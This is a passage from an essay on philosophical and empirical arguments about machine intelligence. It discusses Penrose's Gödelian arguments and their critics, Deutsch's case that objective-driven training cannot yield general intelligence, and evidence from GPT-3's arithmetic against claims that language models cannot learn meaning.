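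Feferman, a logician at Stanford, agrees with Penrose that a computational model of the mind is extremely implausible, but thinks the Gödelian argument does nothing to support that view. He lists several technical errors in *Shadows of the Mind*. For example, Penrose says that a consistent system stays consistent if one adds its Gödel sentence as an axiom. Feferman's counterexample is Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. This system is consistent, because Peano arithmetic can't disprove the false axiom. But its Gödel sentence implies that the system is consistent, and therefore that Peano arithmetic is too, so adding the sentence contradicts the false axiom. Penrose accepted the corrections, and Feferman agrees that the errors alone don't refute the argument.

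Feferman's more important criticism is that Penrose tends to assume mathematicians can trust a system only by grasping what it is about and seeing that its axioms are true. According to Feferman, they can also use proof theory, which derives the consistency of one system from that of another they have more reason to trust. Most everyday mathematics fits into fairly weak systems, and all the mathematics used in science apparently fits into a system that proof theory shows to be consistent if Peano arithmetic is. If so, confidence in ordinary mathematics doesn't depend on direct insight into a realm of infinite sets.

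Feferman's own reason for doubting the computational view is that mathematicians find proofs through heuristics, insight and inspiration, not by going through all possible proofs in order. But a language model is a computer program, and it doesn't find proofs that way either. His observation counts against only one method of finding proofs, unlike Gödel's theorem, which applies to every program.

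### The "I am F" argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a subtler argument, which Penrose presented partly as a conversation with a robot mathematician. Chalmers thought that most commentators had missed it, and Penrose agreed. It avoids the question of whether anyone could look at F and see that it is sound. In the version Penrose gave in 1996, a mathematician considers a system F and reasons as follows:

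1. Suppose that I am F, in the sense that F captures every method of mathematical proof available to human beings.
2. Then F is sound, because our methods of proof are sound. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". Under the supposition this axiom is true, so F′ is sound as well.
3. A sound system is consistent, so its Gödel sentence G(F′) is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ does not prove G(F′).
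5. But I have just derived G(F′) from the supposition that I am F. If I am F, then F′ has all my methods of proof and also has the supposition as an axiom, so it should be able to derive G(F′) too.
6. Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other system in place of F.

Chalmers summarizes the argument as starting from "I know that I am F", and he takes it to show only that people could never discover which formal system they are. Even that would trouble defenders of AI, because it would rule out a discovery that brain science might one day make. Penrose insists that it is enough to suppose "I am F", without knowing it. If he is right, no formal system that people could ever write down captures human mathematics, whether or not anyone suspects that it does.

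Chalmers found no obvious flaw in the argument, but he eventually located the problem in step 2, where the mathematician is certain that human methods of proof are sound. He argues that this certainty leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the mathematician is a computer. He credits the main idea to discussions with Daryl McCullough, who raised a similar objection in *Can Humans Escape Gödel?* (1995).

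The proof concerns any reasoner, human or machine, that can do ordinary arithmetic. "⊢ A" means that the reasoner can assert A with complete certainty, and B(A) means that the reasoner believes A. Chalmers makes four assumptions:

1. If ⊢ A, then ⊢ B(A).
2. ⊢ (B(A) and B(A → C)) → B(C)
3. ⊢ B(A) → B(B(A))
4. ⊢ not B(false)

The first three say that the reasoner can tell what it believes, can draw simple inferences, and knows both of these facts about itself. The fourth says that it is certain of its own consistency. The method that produced G(F) now gives a sentence G that is true exactly if the reasoner does not believe it. The rest follows:

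5. ⊢ G ↔ not B(G). This is just what G means.
6. ⊢ B(G) → B(not B(G)). By line 5, G implies "not B(G)", and by 1 and 2 a reasoner that believes G also believes what follows from it.
7. ⊢ B(G) → B(B(G)). This is assumption 3 applied to G.
8. ⊢ B(G) → B(false). By 6 and 7, a reasoner that believed G would believe both B(G) and its negation, and therefore a falsehood.
9. ⊢ B(false) → B(G). A falsehood implies everything, so by 1 and 2 a reasoner that believed one would believe G too.
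10. ⊢ G ↔ not B(false). Lines 8 and 9 make B(G) and B(false) equivalent, so one can replace the other in line 5.
11. ⊢ B(G). Lines 4 and 10 give G, and assumption 1 then gives B(G).
12. ⊢ B(false). This follows from lines 8 and 11.

Line 12 contradicts line 4. Informally, the reasoner thinks, "If I believed G, I would be contradicting myself. I never contradict myself, so I don't believe G. But G means that I don't believe G, so G is true." The reasoner now believes G and has contradicted itself.

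None of the twelve lines mentions a computer or a formal system. A being with non-computable powers would reach the same contradiction if it were equally certain that its own reasoning was sound. Chalmers therefore thinks Penrose blamed the wrong assumption for the contradiction. Human reasoning may well be sound, but people can't be completely certain that it is, and step 2 fails without that certainty.

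### Can a restriction save the argument?

Penrose replied that Chalmers had let his reasoner assert too many kinds of statement. He imagined a reasoner that asserts all the true P-sentences and nothing else. It can be privately certain, without contradiction, that it never makes a mistake. Chalmers's sentence G is about the reasoner's own beliefs and is not a P-sentence, so the reasoner never has to assert it. Penrose says the "I am F" argument needs soundness only for P-sentences, in which case Chalmers's objection would not apply to it.

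The example shows that a reasoner can trust itself without contradiction if its assertions are limited in this way, but not that the "I am F" argument works under the same limit. The sentence "I am F" is not a P-sentence, and the mathematician has to reason about what F would prove if it contained that sentence. The argument therefore seems to need notions of truth and provability that apply to sentences that themselves mention truth and provability. Such notions are risky because they allow sentences like "This sentence is not true", which is false if it is true and true if it is false.

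Later logicians found the difficulty here. In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument* (2003), Shapiro concluded that the argument appears to use unrestricted notions of truth and knowability, which would make its premises inconsistent. Stern showed in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formal version of the argument. He constructed a theory in which Penrose's general strategy succeeds, but he considers the resulting argument implausible.

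Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, used a formal system called DTK, which avoids the paradoxes by treating some sentences as neither true nor false. Penrose's argument is invalid in DTK. One can prove there Gödel's claim that either the mind surpasses every machine or there are absolutely unsolvable problems, but one cannot prove or refute either half of it. Koellner gives reasons to think that other plausible theories of truth would not change this.

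Penrose still has defenders. Corradini and Galvan (2021), in *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, argue that the two steps Koellner rejects are acceptable if the sentences involved are read as being about arithmetic. In *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System* (2024), they make a more limited claim. They accept that a formal system might match everything people can know in arithmetic, but prove that people could then know something outside pure arithmetic that the system can't derive. In this sense, they hold that a mind and a machine always differ.

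They also point out that minds could differ from machines without being superior to them. Their result leaves open the possibility that a machine could prove arithmetical statements no human could ever know, although people could not then know that the machine was consistent. So even if this defence of Penrose is correct, it sets no upper limit on what a machine can prove in arithmetic.

### Four positions on minds and computers

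Penrose's main subject in these books was consciousness, and mathematics was his evidence. He distinguished four positions:

- A: all thinking is computation, and carrying out the right computation is enough to produce awareness.
- B: the brain's physical activity produces awareness. A computer could simulate that activity, but the simulation would not be aware.
- C: the brain's physical activity produces awareness, and no computer could even simulate that activity properly.
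- D: science can't explain awareness in physical, computational or any other terms.

Penrose holds C, the only one of the four positions that gives a reason to expect machines to fall short in what they do. According to A and B, a good enough simulation of a mathematician would produce the same theorems and the same conversation as the original. A and B differ only about whether the simulation would have any experience, so no test of performance could decide between them. D doesn't imply a limit on performance either, because it is about explanation. Chalmers combines D with A, holding that the right computation would produce awareness but would not explain it.

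Even C makes no definite prediction without a further premise. A pocket calculator multiplies without simulating a brain, so a machine that can't simulate the brain's activity may still get the same results by different means. C limits computers only on tasks that require the non-computable activity itself, and Penrose has to say which tasks those are.

### Collapse in microtubules

Position C also requires a physical process that no computer can simulate. Ordinary quantum theory doesn't supply one, because a computer can in principle calculate its probabilities to any desired accuracy. Penrose therefore expects a new, non-computable theory that will unite quantum and classical physics. In 1996 he acknowledged that nobody had yet discovered it. Deutsch rejects the idea of non-computable physics because he holds that a computer can simulate any physical process.

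In quantum theory a particle can be in a superposition of two places, but anyone who measures its position finds it in only one of them. Physicists call this change the collapse of the wave function, and they disagree about what it is. Penrose thinks that it is a real event caused by gravity, which happens whether or not anyone makes a measurement. A mass in two places at once would curve space-time in two different ways, and in his view such a state is unstable. He estimates its lifetime as

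τ ≈ ħ / E

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E measures how far the two gravitational fields differ. Larger masses in more widely separated positions give a larger E and collapse sooner.

Penrose (2019) holds in *AI, Consciousness, Computation, and Physical Law* that these collapses happen in a way that cannot be computed and that experiments should be able to detect them. He also suggests that a moment of "proto-consciousness" accompanies each one. Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, proposed that the brain's collapses take place in microtubules, the protein tubes that form part of a cell's skeleton. Penrose and Hameroff call their joint theory orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR, because the brain is supposed to coordinate vast numbers of collapses into a conscious experience.

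The usual objection is that the brain is too warm and wet for superpositions to last. Contact with surrounding molecules destroys the relation between the parts of a superposition, a process called decoherence. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Brain processes relevant to thought take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times longer.

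Hameroff and two physicists replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a different model. Using different values for the distance between the superposed states and the electrical properties of the surroundings, they calculated 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. This is up to a billion times longer than Tegmark's figure but still shorter than most brain processes. To make up the difference, they suggested that ordered water and a layer of charged particles might protect the microtubules.

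Both sides can now cite experiments. In 2020, physicists working under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy reported a search for the faint radiation that the simplest theory of gravitational collapse predicts. They found too little of it, which ruled out that theory but not every version of gravitational collapse. In 2024, Michael Wiest and colleagues at Wellesley College reported that rats given a drug that binds to microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. In 2025, Wiest argued that this and other findings support a quantum theory of consciousness. The rat experiment suggests that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia, but the drug could work through ordinary chemistry. The result is therefore poor evidence for quantum superpositions and no evidence that anything in the brain is non-computable.

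Chalmers has a different objection, which measuring decoherence would not resolve. Penrose doubts that computation could produce consciousness because it is hard to see why a computation should come with any inner experience, but Chalmers argues that it is just as hard to see why a quantum process in a microtubule should.

### What Penrose expected machines to be unable to do

Some of Penrose's predictions about behaviour don't depend on his physics. The philosopher Tim Maudlin had objected that a person says and writes only a finite amount in a lifetime, so some program could produce the same output. Penrose answered that a program storing a reply to every possible question would be impossibly large, and that whoever wrote the replies would need the understanding the program was supposed to do without. He expected that sensitive enough questioning would, in most cases, eventually reveal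 a computer's lack of understanding.

This is a good answer to the idea of a stored list, but it doesn't apply to neural networks, which don't look up their replies. Penrose did consider robots with trained neural networks. He wrote that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could achieve the easy-flowing, intelligent-sounding dialogue of the robot in his book, which is a stronger claim than that careful questioning would expose it. Language models now produce such dialogue every day, so he was wrong about this.

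Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem concerns the P-sentences that an ideal mathematician could establish. It implies nothing about fluent conversation, so it never supported his prediction, and the prediction's failure doesn't refute it. Penrose got from the argument to the prediction by assuming that intelligent conversation requires the kind of understanding he thought he had found in mathematics.

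More recently, Penrose has put less weight on performance. In the 2019 talk, he used examples from chess and mathematics to argue that conscious understanding is essentially distinct from computation. He also gave an interview after the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics went to AI researchers. According to a machine-made summary on the website TubeGraph, he accepts that AI will probably surpass people at many tasks but denies that a computer can ever be conscious. The summary is weak evidence for his exact views, but if it is roughly right, position C now predicts failure only on tasks that nobody could do without understanding, and mathematics is the example he has defended longest.

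## 1985 to 2019: Deutsch's argument that training to a fixed objective cannot produce general intelligence

Deutsch shares Penrose's view that computer programs have so far understood nothing, but he blames the way developers create the programs, not the computers that run them.

### Why a computer could do what a brain does

Turing did not show that physical objects can compute only what his machines can, and a brain is a physical object. In 1985 Deutsch took up this gap. He described a universal quantum computer, which works with superpositions as well as definite symbols, and proved that it can do any computation that any other quantum computer can. He explained what follows from this in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a podcast with the psychologist who had questioned Chomsky at MIT:

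1. The universal quantum computer can do any computation that a physical object can do.
2. A universal Turing machine can compute the same functions, though it may take far longer.
3. An everyday computer is a universal Turing machine with limited memory.
4. So, given enough time and memory, some program would make a computer do whatever a brain does.

This principle, the universality of computation, implies that the program exists, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find or run it. A straightforward simulation of 300 particles with two possible states each has to keep track of 2^300 numbers, or about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Pinker objected that a universal machine doesn't come equipped to converse or drive a car. Deutsch agreed, saying that the machine lacks the knowledge and that the real problem is to create the knowledge needed to write the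 program.

Deutsch told Naval (2024), in *The Deutsch Files III*, that the proof also depends on quantum theory. He expects a better theory to replace quantum theory one day, and Penrose hopes to find non-computable physics in such a successor. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch answered suggestions of this kind with the example of a theory that a robot reciting prepared answers had replaced his interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, a minute earlier. Nothing said in the next few minutes could refute this theory, but it is a bad one because anyone could say the same about anything. Similarly, someone who claims that no computer can simulate a brain has to explain why not.

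### Hard-to-vary explanations and universal explainers

Deutsch uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a program that can create new explanations as people do. He considers an explanation good if it is hard to vary, meaning that nobody can change its details without spoiling its account of the facts. His best-known example, from *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), is the cause of the seasons. In Greek myth, winter comes because Persephone has to return to Hades in the underworld every year and her mother, Demeter, grieves. A storyteller could replace the grief with revenge, or change the gods, and the story would still explain why winter comes every year. If the Greeks had learned that Australia is warm when Greece is cold, they could have adjusted the story again. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere gets more direct sunlight for half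 the year. This implies that the hemispheres have opposite seasons, and no one can remove that implication and keep the rest of the explanation.

Deutsch calls people universal explainers because he thinks they can create and understand any explanation that can be understood. An AGI would be one too, so it would have the same range as a human mind. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that people cannot understand some ideas, just as apes cannot understand quantum mechanics. Deutsch replies that brains can already run any program, within limits of speed and memory that technology can extend. If some idea required special hardware, that hardware would be another computer, and people could add its functions to their own.

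This reply relies on more than the 1985 result. A contributor to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a LessWrong discussion, recalls that in kindergarten he knew enough arithmetic to learn the symbol manipulations of logic. He could have carried out any computation, but he would have had no idea why he was doing it. A laptop is also universal in this sense, and by Deutsch's own account it explains nothing. Being able to run any program is therefore different from being able to understand any explanation, and Deutsch needs a separate argument for the second.

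### From Popper to the chess engine

Deutsch's case against current methods begins with the philosopher Karl Popper's account of how knowledge grows. He never set it out as a formal proof, but one can reconstruct it in six steps:

1. Nobody can derive an explanation from data.
2. Bayesian updating, the standard mathematical rule for learning from evidence, only chooses among guesses that someone has already made.
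3. New explanations therefore come from conjecture and criticism. A thinker makes a guess and then tries to find and remove its errors.
4. Objectives are ideas too, so a thinker has to be able to criticise and revise them.
5. Developers improve a program with a fixed, testable objective by keeping it away from ideas that don't serve that objective.
6. So such a program lacks the freedom it would need to create explanations, and getting better at its objective doesn't bring it closer to AGI.

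Deutsch's argument begins with Popper's rejection of induction, the supposed method of reasoning from repeated observations to a general theory. In a 2012 essay for *Aeon*, Deutsch recalled seeing thousands of calendars on which the year began with 19. Those observations alone would have led him to expect another 19, but he wasn't surprised when a year began with 20, because he knew how calendars work.

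Bayes' theorem says how evidence e should change the probability of a hypothesis h:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Deutsch uses an example of learning by imitation to show that Bayes' theorem cannot supply a new hypothesis. Suppose a child in prehistoric times sees an adult cut a groove in a piece of wood, and thinks it equally likely that the adult is decorating the wood or making a handle. The adult then gathers dry kindling. If the child thinks this had a 10% chance of happening under the first hypothesis and 20% under the second, the theorem raises the probability of the handle from a half to two thirds. But the adult is actually making a fire, and the child cannot discover this by updating because it was not one of the hypotheses.

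Step 4 rests on the claim that nobody can know in advance which ideas a problem will require. Deutsch told Pinker that if someone in 1900 had asked how to generate enough electricity for the year 2000, no expert would have said the answer lay in the properties of uranium. A machine built in 1900 without the ability to think about uranium could never have invented nuclear power.

*Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), an essay by Deutsch, uses the example of a chess engine. Any position leads to a finite but enormous tree of possible continuations, and the engine has to find one that ends in checkmate or at least a draw. According to Deutsch, every advance since Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the search more narrowly to promising branches. An AGI could also learn to win at chess, but it could decline to play, choose the most interesting move instead of the best one,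 or invent a new game. A chess engine can't consider any of these options, and Deutsch says this inability is the means by which it plays chess.

### What Deutsch said about improving existing programs

Deutsch made his most direct claim against scaling in the 2012 essay. In a passage quoted in ArnoldIT's blog post *Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), he says that programs cannot achieve what distinguishes human brains "merely by improving their performance at tasks that they currently do perform", however great the improvement. His example was Watson, the IBM program that had beaten the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* He remarked that no journal of new discoveries would ever publish a *Jeopardy!* answer. He had already applied the idea to chatbots in *The Beginning of Infinity*, where he wrote that even if they became much better at imitating people, they would be no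 closer to thinking.

In 2019 Deutsch turned from performance to method, arguing that the technique of "defining a testable objective and training the program to meet it" would "have to be dropped" to produce general intelligence. Pretraining and reinforcement learning both use this technique, and Deutsch had scorned learning by reward for years. In an abridged version of the 2012 essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he compares the belief that a machine could turn rewards and punishments into ideas to the medieval belief that infections could be treated by balancing the humours.

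Deutsch is still not pessimistic about AGI. People have general intelligence and apes don't, so he reasons that the information needed for it must lie in the small number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He thinks a single idea might be all that is missing. Participants in a LessWrong discussion of the essay, *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, pointed out that programmers have no artificial chimpanzee to start from. If intelligence requires four components and chimpanzees have three of them, the fourth may be small, but programmers still have to build all four.

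### Can a trained network learn to guess?

Popper's point about induction is that observations never logically imply the theory that explains them, since other theories always fit the same observations. This doesn't rule out a machine shaped by observations producing good guesses. Training corrects the errors of a network that starts out random, so we needn't suppose that the finished network was derived from the data, any more than a child's grasp of language was.

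The calendar example is also less damaging to statistical methods than it seems. A participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that a program given every year from 1900 to 1999 could infer how digits carry over and predict 2000. He conceded that the same data fit a rule under which 1900 follows 1999, so Popper's logical point stands. But a program also trained on other number sequences would have good grounds for choosing the first rule. Deutsch's own expectation came from similar knowledge, much of which he had learned from other people. He would add that he had to recreate that knowledge in his own mind by guessing what they meant. That may be right about human learning, but it does not rule out a network learning to do the same.

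Several participants raised a mathematical answer to Premise 2. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a form of Bayesian learning that begins with every hypothesis a computer program can express, including one about the fire-maker's purpose. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^−n, so a hypothesis that needs ten more bits than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Evidence then eliminates the programs that make wrong predictions.

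However, no computer can carry out Solomonoff's method in full, and there are about 10^301 programs of 1,000 bits alone. The hard part is finding the few good ones in a reasonable time. One participant insisted that creativity is just search, and another replied that this was as helpful as saying that dark matter is just physics. By 2019 Deutsch accepted that the quest for understanding is, in the broadest sense, a search through a vast space of ideas, but he denied that the search has a predetermined objective. His case against training therefore depends much more on premises 4 and 5 than on anything Popper proved about induction.

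Deutsch had a further reason for thinking that nobody could specify the objective. If a programmer wants a new explanation of dark matter and gives the program a list of acceptable answers, the programmer has already thought of them, so the program's answer won't be new. The LessWrong reply was that the program needs a test rather than a list, and can check its guesses against astronomical data. It is true that a test doesn't require knowing the answer, since mathematicians can check a proof they haven't seen before. But an explanation can fit the data and still be bad, as the Persephone myth fit every winter the Greeks observed. To recognise a good explanation, a program would also have to judge whether it is hard to vary, and in 2012 nobody knew how to automate that judgement.

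### Evolution as a precedent

Natural selection creates knowledge without understanding. Genes vary blindly, and those that spread more copies of themselves survive. Selection by this one unchanging criterion produced people, who are universal explainers. They choose their own goals and sometimes decide to have no children. If evolution could do this, one can ask why training to a fixed objective could not.

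Deutsch told Naval that evolution is not only slower than thought but also more limited, because it has to proceed by small steps and every intermediate organism has to be viable. A limb can become a wing only if the animal can survive with each version in between. Evolution could therefore never produce a system for deflecting asteroids, because big impacts are millions of years apart and a partial defence is no use in between. An engineer can go straight to the idea of a differently shaped tailplane and criticise it before anyone builds an aeroplane that can't fly.

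This explains well why people can do things that evolution can't, but it compares evolution with the minds it produced, whereas the objection compares evolution with training. Training also moves in small steps, each of which usually has to reduce the errors a little. Like evolution, it may be unable to leap to an explanation and still produce a program that can. Deutsch does not call this impossible. In 2019 he considered evolving AGIs from a population of ape-like programs in a virtual world, and objected on moral grounds that the experiment, if it worked, would cause immense suffering on the way.

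His theory of human origins makes the objection stronger. He argues in the same essay that brains evolved to preserve culture through imitation rather than to innovate, since for hundreds of thousands of years progress was too slow to benefit anyone within a lifetime. To copy a complicated new behaviour, a child has to guess what each part of it is for, and this ability to guess can be used for anything else. If pressure to imitate produced creativity once, training a network to predict what people will write next might conceivably do so again. Deutsch distinguishes real imitation from "aping", which relies on inborn tricks and works only for fairly simple behaviour. He wrote in 2019 that no existing AI could imitate novel complex behaviour. This leaves him with an empirical claim about what a trained imitator can do.

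The precedent of evolution doesn't show that training will succeed. Evolution took billions of years and worked on organisms that had to survive in a physical world among others of their kind. Deutsch also argued in 2012 that programmers can't evolve a program to pass Turing's conversational test, because an automatic judge would need the ability they were trying to create. But our ancestors evolved without anyone judging their conversation, as the LessWrong participants noted, and a rough signal of progress may be enough. The participants suggested starting with games such as Go and poker.

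### Whether a creative machine needs to choose its own goals

Pinker attacked premise 4. Following the philosopher David Hume, he holds that what a system wants is independent of how intelligent it is, so a machine given the problem of finding a new melody or a new cure could be inventive about that problem without wanting anything else. Deutsch replied that a machine can't be both creative and obedient. When Deutsch brought up uranium, Pinker granted that the machine should have no limits on its knowledge, but asked why it should have none on its goals. Deutsch answered that a creative system always faces conflicting goals. A machine trying to generate electricity in 1900 would have to choose between steam, electrochemistry and solar power. It would need values to make that choice, and if it couldn't change them, it would eventually reach a dead end.

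Pinker has the stronger argument here. Steam and solar power are means to an end, and in Deutsch's example the end, cheap electricity, never changes. A machine could keep revising its plans while pursuing that one goal. Deutsch could have made more use of the history. The physicists who first studied radioactivity were not trying to power cities, and a machine whose only goal was electricity might have had no reason to study it. That suggests that a fixed goal can be a handicap when the useful discovery comes from seemingly unrelated research, but not that it makes creativity impossible.

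A chess program with a fixed goal can still find new ways to reach it. Patel gave the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, with almost no chess knowledge built in. Deutsch accepted that such a program might find good strategies in chess, but said it could not do so in the economy, where most value comes from new ideas such as the smartphone. He said no program short of an AGI could have had that idea when most people thought it wouldn't work.

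The word "objective" is also ambiguous. In training, the objective is the score that determines how the parameters change. The finished program need not represent or pursue it, just as people need not care about spreading their genes. Premise 5 is plausible for a chess engine, whose search uses the goal of checkmate at every move. But by 2019 Deutsch had not supplied the argument needed to apply it to a network trained to predict text written by people with every kind of purpose.

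Deutsch and Pinker also disagreed about ChatGPT. Pinker thought its poem about electrons, which Deutsch had reproduced on his website, was pretty creative. Deutsch replied that even a calculator can produce a number nobody has seen before. He is right that novelty is not enough for creativity, but a poem also has to make sense, which most new strings of words don't.

### Whether creativity comes in degrees

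Deutsch's claim that improving AI brings it no closer to AGI holds only if creativity is all or nothing. If creativity came in degrees, a program could acquire a little, and more training might add to it. Dwarkesh Patel made the most sustained attack on this point in *Contra David Deutsch on AI* (2022), which argues that the universal-explainer hypothesis can't explain why some animals are smart and some people are not.

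In the interview, Patel cited a survey that put 21 to 24% of American adults at the lowest level of literacy, where people can't reliably add up a bank deposit slip. He doubted that they could all learn to create the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, except in cases of brain damage, the difference lies in ideas and interests, and so in software. He gave the analogy of a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but doesn't want to go through learning it. Patel then mentioned identical twins raised apart, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that some unidentified trait might lead different parents to treat such twins alike, perhaps around the age of four. By his own standard this is a poor explanation, because an unidentified trait could account for any result. He could still be right about universality, since two people can differ greatly in how fast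 they learn and still be able to learn the same things.

Animals are a harder case for Deutsch. Patel described a cat that climbs onto a worktop and jumps at a door handle, though it has never seen another cat do so, which looks like a conjecture followed by a test. Deutsch attributes it to a sophisticated program in the cat's genes, which evolved for jumping on branches and also works on handles. He said that a wolf chasing a rabbit, a similar case, involves no creativity because the same program would make the next wolf do the same thing in the same circumstances. But repeatability can't be what separates instinct from thought, because he allowed in 2019 that an AGI could be a deterministic program, and two copies of that program would also do the same thing in the same circumstances.

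Deutsch gave a better criterion in the same interview, the ability to tell stories, which he regards as the same kind of activity as explaining. A wolf can run away from danger but can't tell a story about it. The criterion works well for animals but is awkward for machines, because language models tell stories fluently and Deutsch would have to say that their stories don't count.

### Goertzel's reply and the missing theory

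The AI researcher Ben Goertzel answered Deutsch in 2012 with *The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet*. He blamed the lack of AGI on weak hardware, meagre funding and the difficulty of making many complex components work together. He wrote that money should go to engineers building large integrated systems if he was right, and to philosophers of mind if Deutsch was. ArnoldIT quotes the reply but wrongly credits it to Ray Kurzweil.

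This is a rival explanation for the lack of progress and does not refute any of Deutsch's premises. It did imply that more hardware and money would help, and developers have since tried both. Their success with language models supports Goertzel on hardware and money more than on his third point, joining many different components together, because most of the improvement came from training single large networks.

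Deutsch does not claim to have proved that Goertzel's route must fail. When an interviewer told him that a journalist had reported him as saying "Popper proves AI can't be super intelligent", he denied it and said that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of what it is. His position is therefore much weaker in form than Penrose's, which appeals to a theorem, and his unqualified statements of 2012 and 2019 are conjectures by his own standards. Without such a theory, developers cannot show that training will lead to AGI either.

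It also makes the conjecture difficult to test. Deutsch thinks that an AGI has no fixed criterion of success, so no benchmark can measure progress towards it. He rejects Turing's test as a guide because a program that fools a judge for longer need not be any closer to thinking. Yet he expects people to recognise an AGI when they see one, and he has said that it would create new explanations and choose its own problems. If a program trained in the way he rejects produced a new explanation that was hard to vary, that would count against him. He later agreed with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on a test of this kind involving quantum gravity.

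## 2019 to 2023: language models improve and Chomsky replies to ChatGPT

Deutsch's criterion, a new explanation that is hard to vary, may take decades to apply, but a narrower prediction about language models failed within six months of the test it was based on. The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a program trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. In December 2019 they asked GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, to continue the words "Three plus five equals" five times. It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text.

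### GPT-3 learns to add

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* described OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, in May 2020, two months before Bender and Koller presented their paper. GPT-3 was also a pure language model, but it had 175 billion parameters, over 200 times as many as the version of GPT-2 that Bender and Koller had tried. The OpenAI researchers gave it 2,000 random problems of each kind, put a few solved examples before each question, and counted only exact answers as correct. They ran the same problems on smaller models, with up to 13 billion parameters.

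| Task | GPT-3 | 13-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 100% | about half |
| Two-digit subtraction | 98.9% | about half |
| Three-digit addition | 80.2% | under 10% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 94.2% | under 10% |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | 25–26% | under 10% |
| Five-digit addition and subtraction | 9–10% | under 10% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 29.2% | under 10% |

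"Three plus five equals eight" is a common phrase, so even one of the word tables Chomsky criticised in the 1950s could learn to complete it. Bender and Koller presumably meant arithmetic in general, where memorising helps less. Two-digit addition has only 10,000 problems, and a model might have met most of them, but three-digit addition has a million. The OpenAI researchers searched the training text for their three-digit test problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. They searched for only two ways of writing each problem, so they may have missed some. But GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which looks like a mistake in calculating rather than remembering.

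GPT-3 had not learned a fully general method for arithmetic. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on these models, reports that GPT-3 did poorly on large numbers, and that models' accuracy in arithmetic closely tracked how often the numbers in a problem occur in text. Much smaller models have since done better. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four models straight after pretraining, three of them with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and they got between 98.5% and 100% of simple additions and subtractions right. Separate pathways in the models handle the different digit positions, even in models that read "147" as a single token. So the prediction about any pure language model was wrong, since these networks did the arithmetic without a calculator.

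### What this does to the thesis about meaning

In their main argument, Bender and Koller imagine an octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two desert islands. It knows no English but is very good at finding patterns, and it learns to imitate one of the two people stranded there. This works for small talk. Then the other person sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, and later begs for a way to fight off a bear with some sticks. The octopus has never connected "coconut" or "stick" with any object, so Bender and Koller expect it to fail. They define meaning as a relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to convey, which is about something outside language. Text contains only the expressions, however much of it there is.

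Bender and Koller treated arithmetic as another external world that a model has to connect words to. Either they were wrong about arithmetic or text can supply more of the external world than they thought. The first seems easier to accept, because facts about numbers are mostly facts about how numbers relate to one another. Text can display those relations in full, but it can only describe a coconut. A model might therefore learn to add from text and still, like the octopus, be unable to connect the word "coconut" to the object. GPT-3 also had trouble with word meanings in the ordinary sense. When the OpenAI researchers asked it whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it was right 49.4% of the time, no better than guessing.

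*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) finds two arguments in Bender and Koller's paper. The first is that a model without contact with the world can't learn to write accurately about it from any feasible amount of text. GPT-3's arithmetic counts against this. The second is that predicting text "cannot in principle" lead to meaning. This is a claim about what understanding is, and no test score bears on it directly.

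Bender and Koller show how the second argument can survive an apparent counterexample. They discuss programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. If these programs ever matched ordinary translation software, they write, that would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might instead mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Someone could say the same of addition. Bender and Koller also exempt any system that learns from more than text, such as one trained on photographs or on examples labelled with the right answer. Chatbots now get several kinds of further training, so the thesis no longer clearly applies to most of the systems people use.

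### "John is too stubborn to talk to"

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a successor to GPT-3, in November 2022. On 8 March 2023, the *New York Times* published Chomsky's response, *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, written with the linguist Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, a director of AI at a technology company. Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) granted that such programs can help with programming or suggest rhymes for light verse, but held that the programs differ so much from human minds that they have "ineradicable defects".

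Chomsky and colleagues' most specific prediction is about the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to". English speakers understand that other people can't usefully talk to John. Chomsky and colleagues write that a program "may well predict" instead that John refuses to talk to someone or other. It might generalize from "John ate an apple" and "John ate", where leaving out the apple means only that he ate something or other. If it treated "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill" the same way, leaving out Bill would mean that John won't talk to somebody. But leaving out "Bill" actually changes John's role from the person who would do the talking to the person others would talk to.

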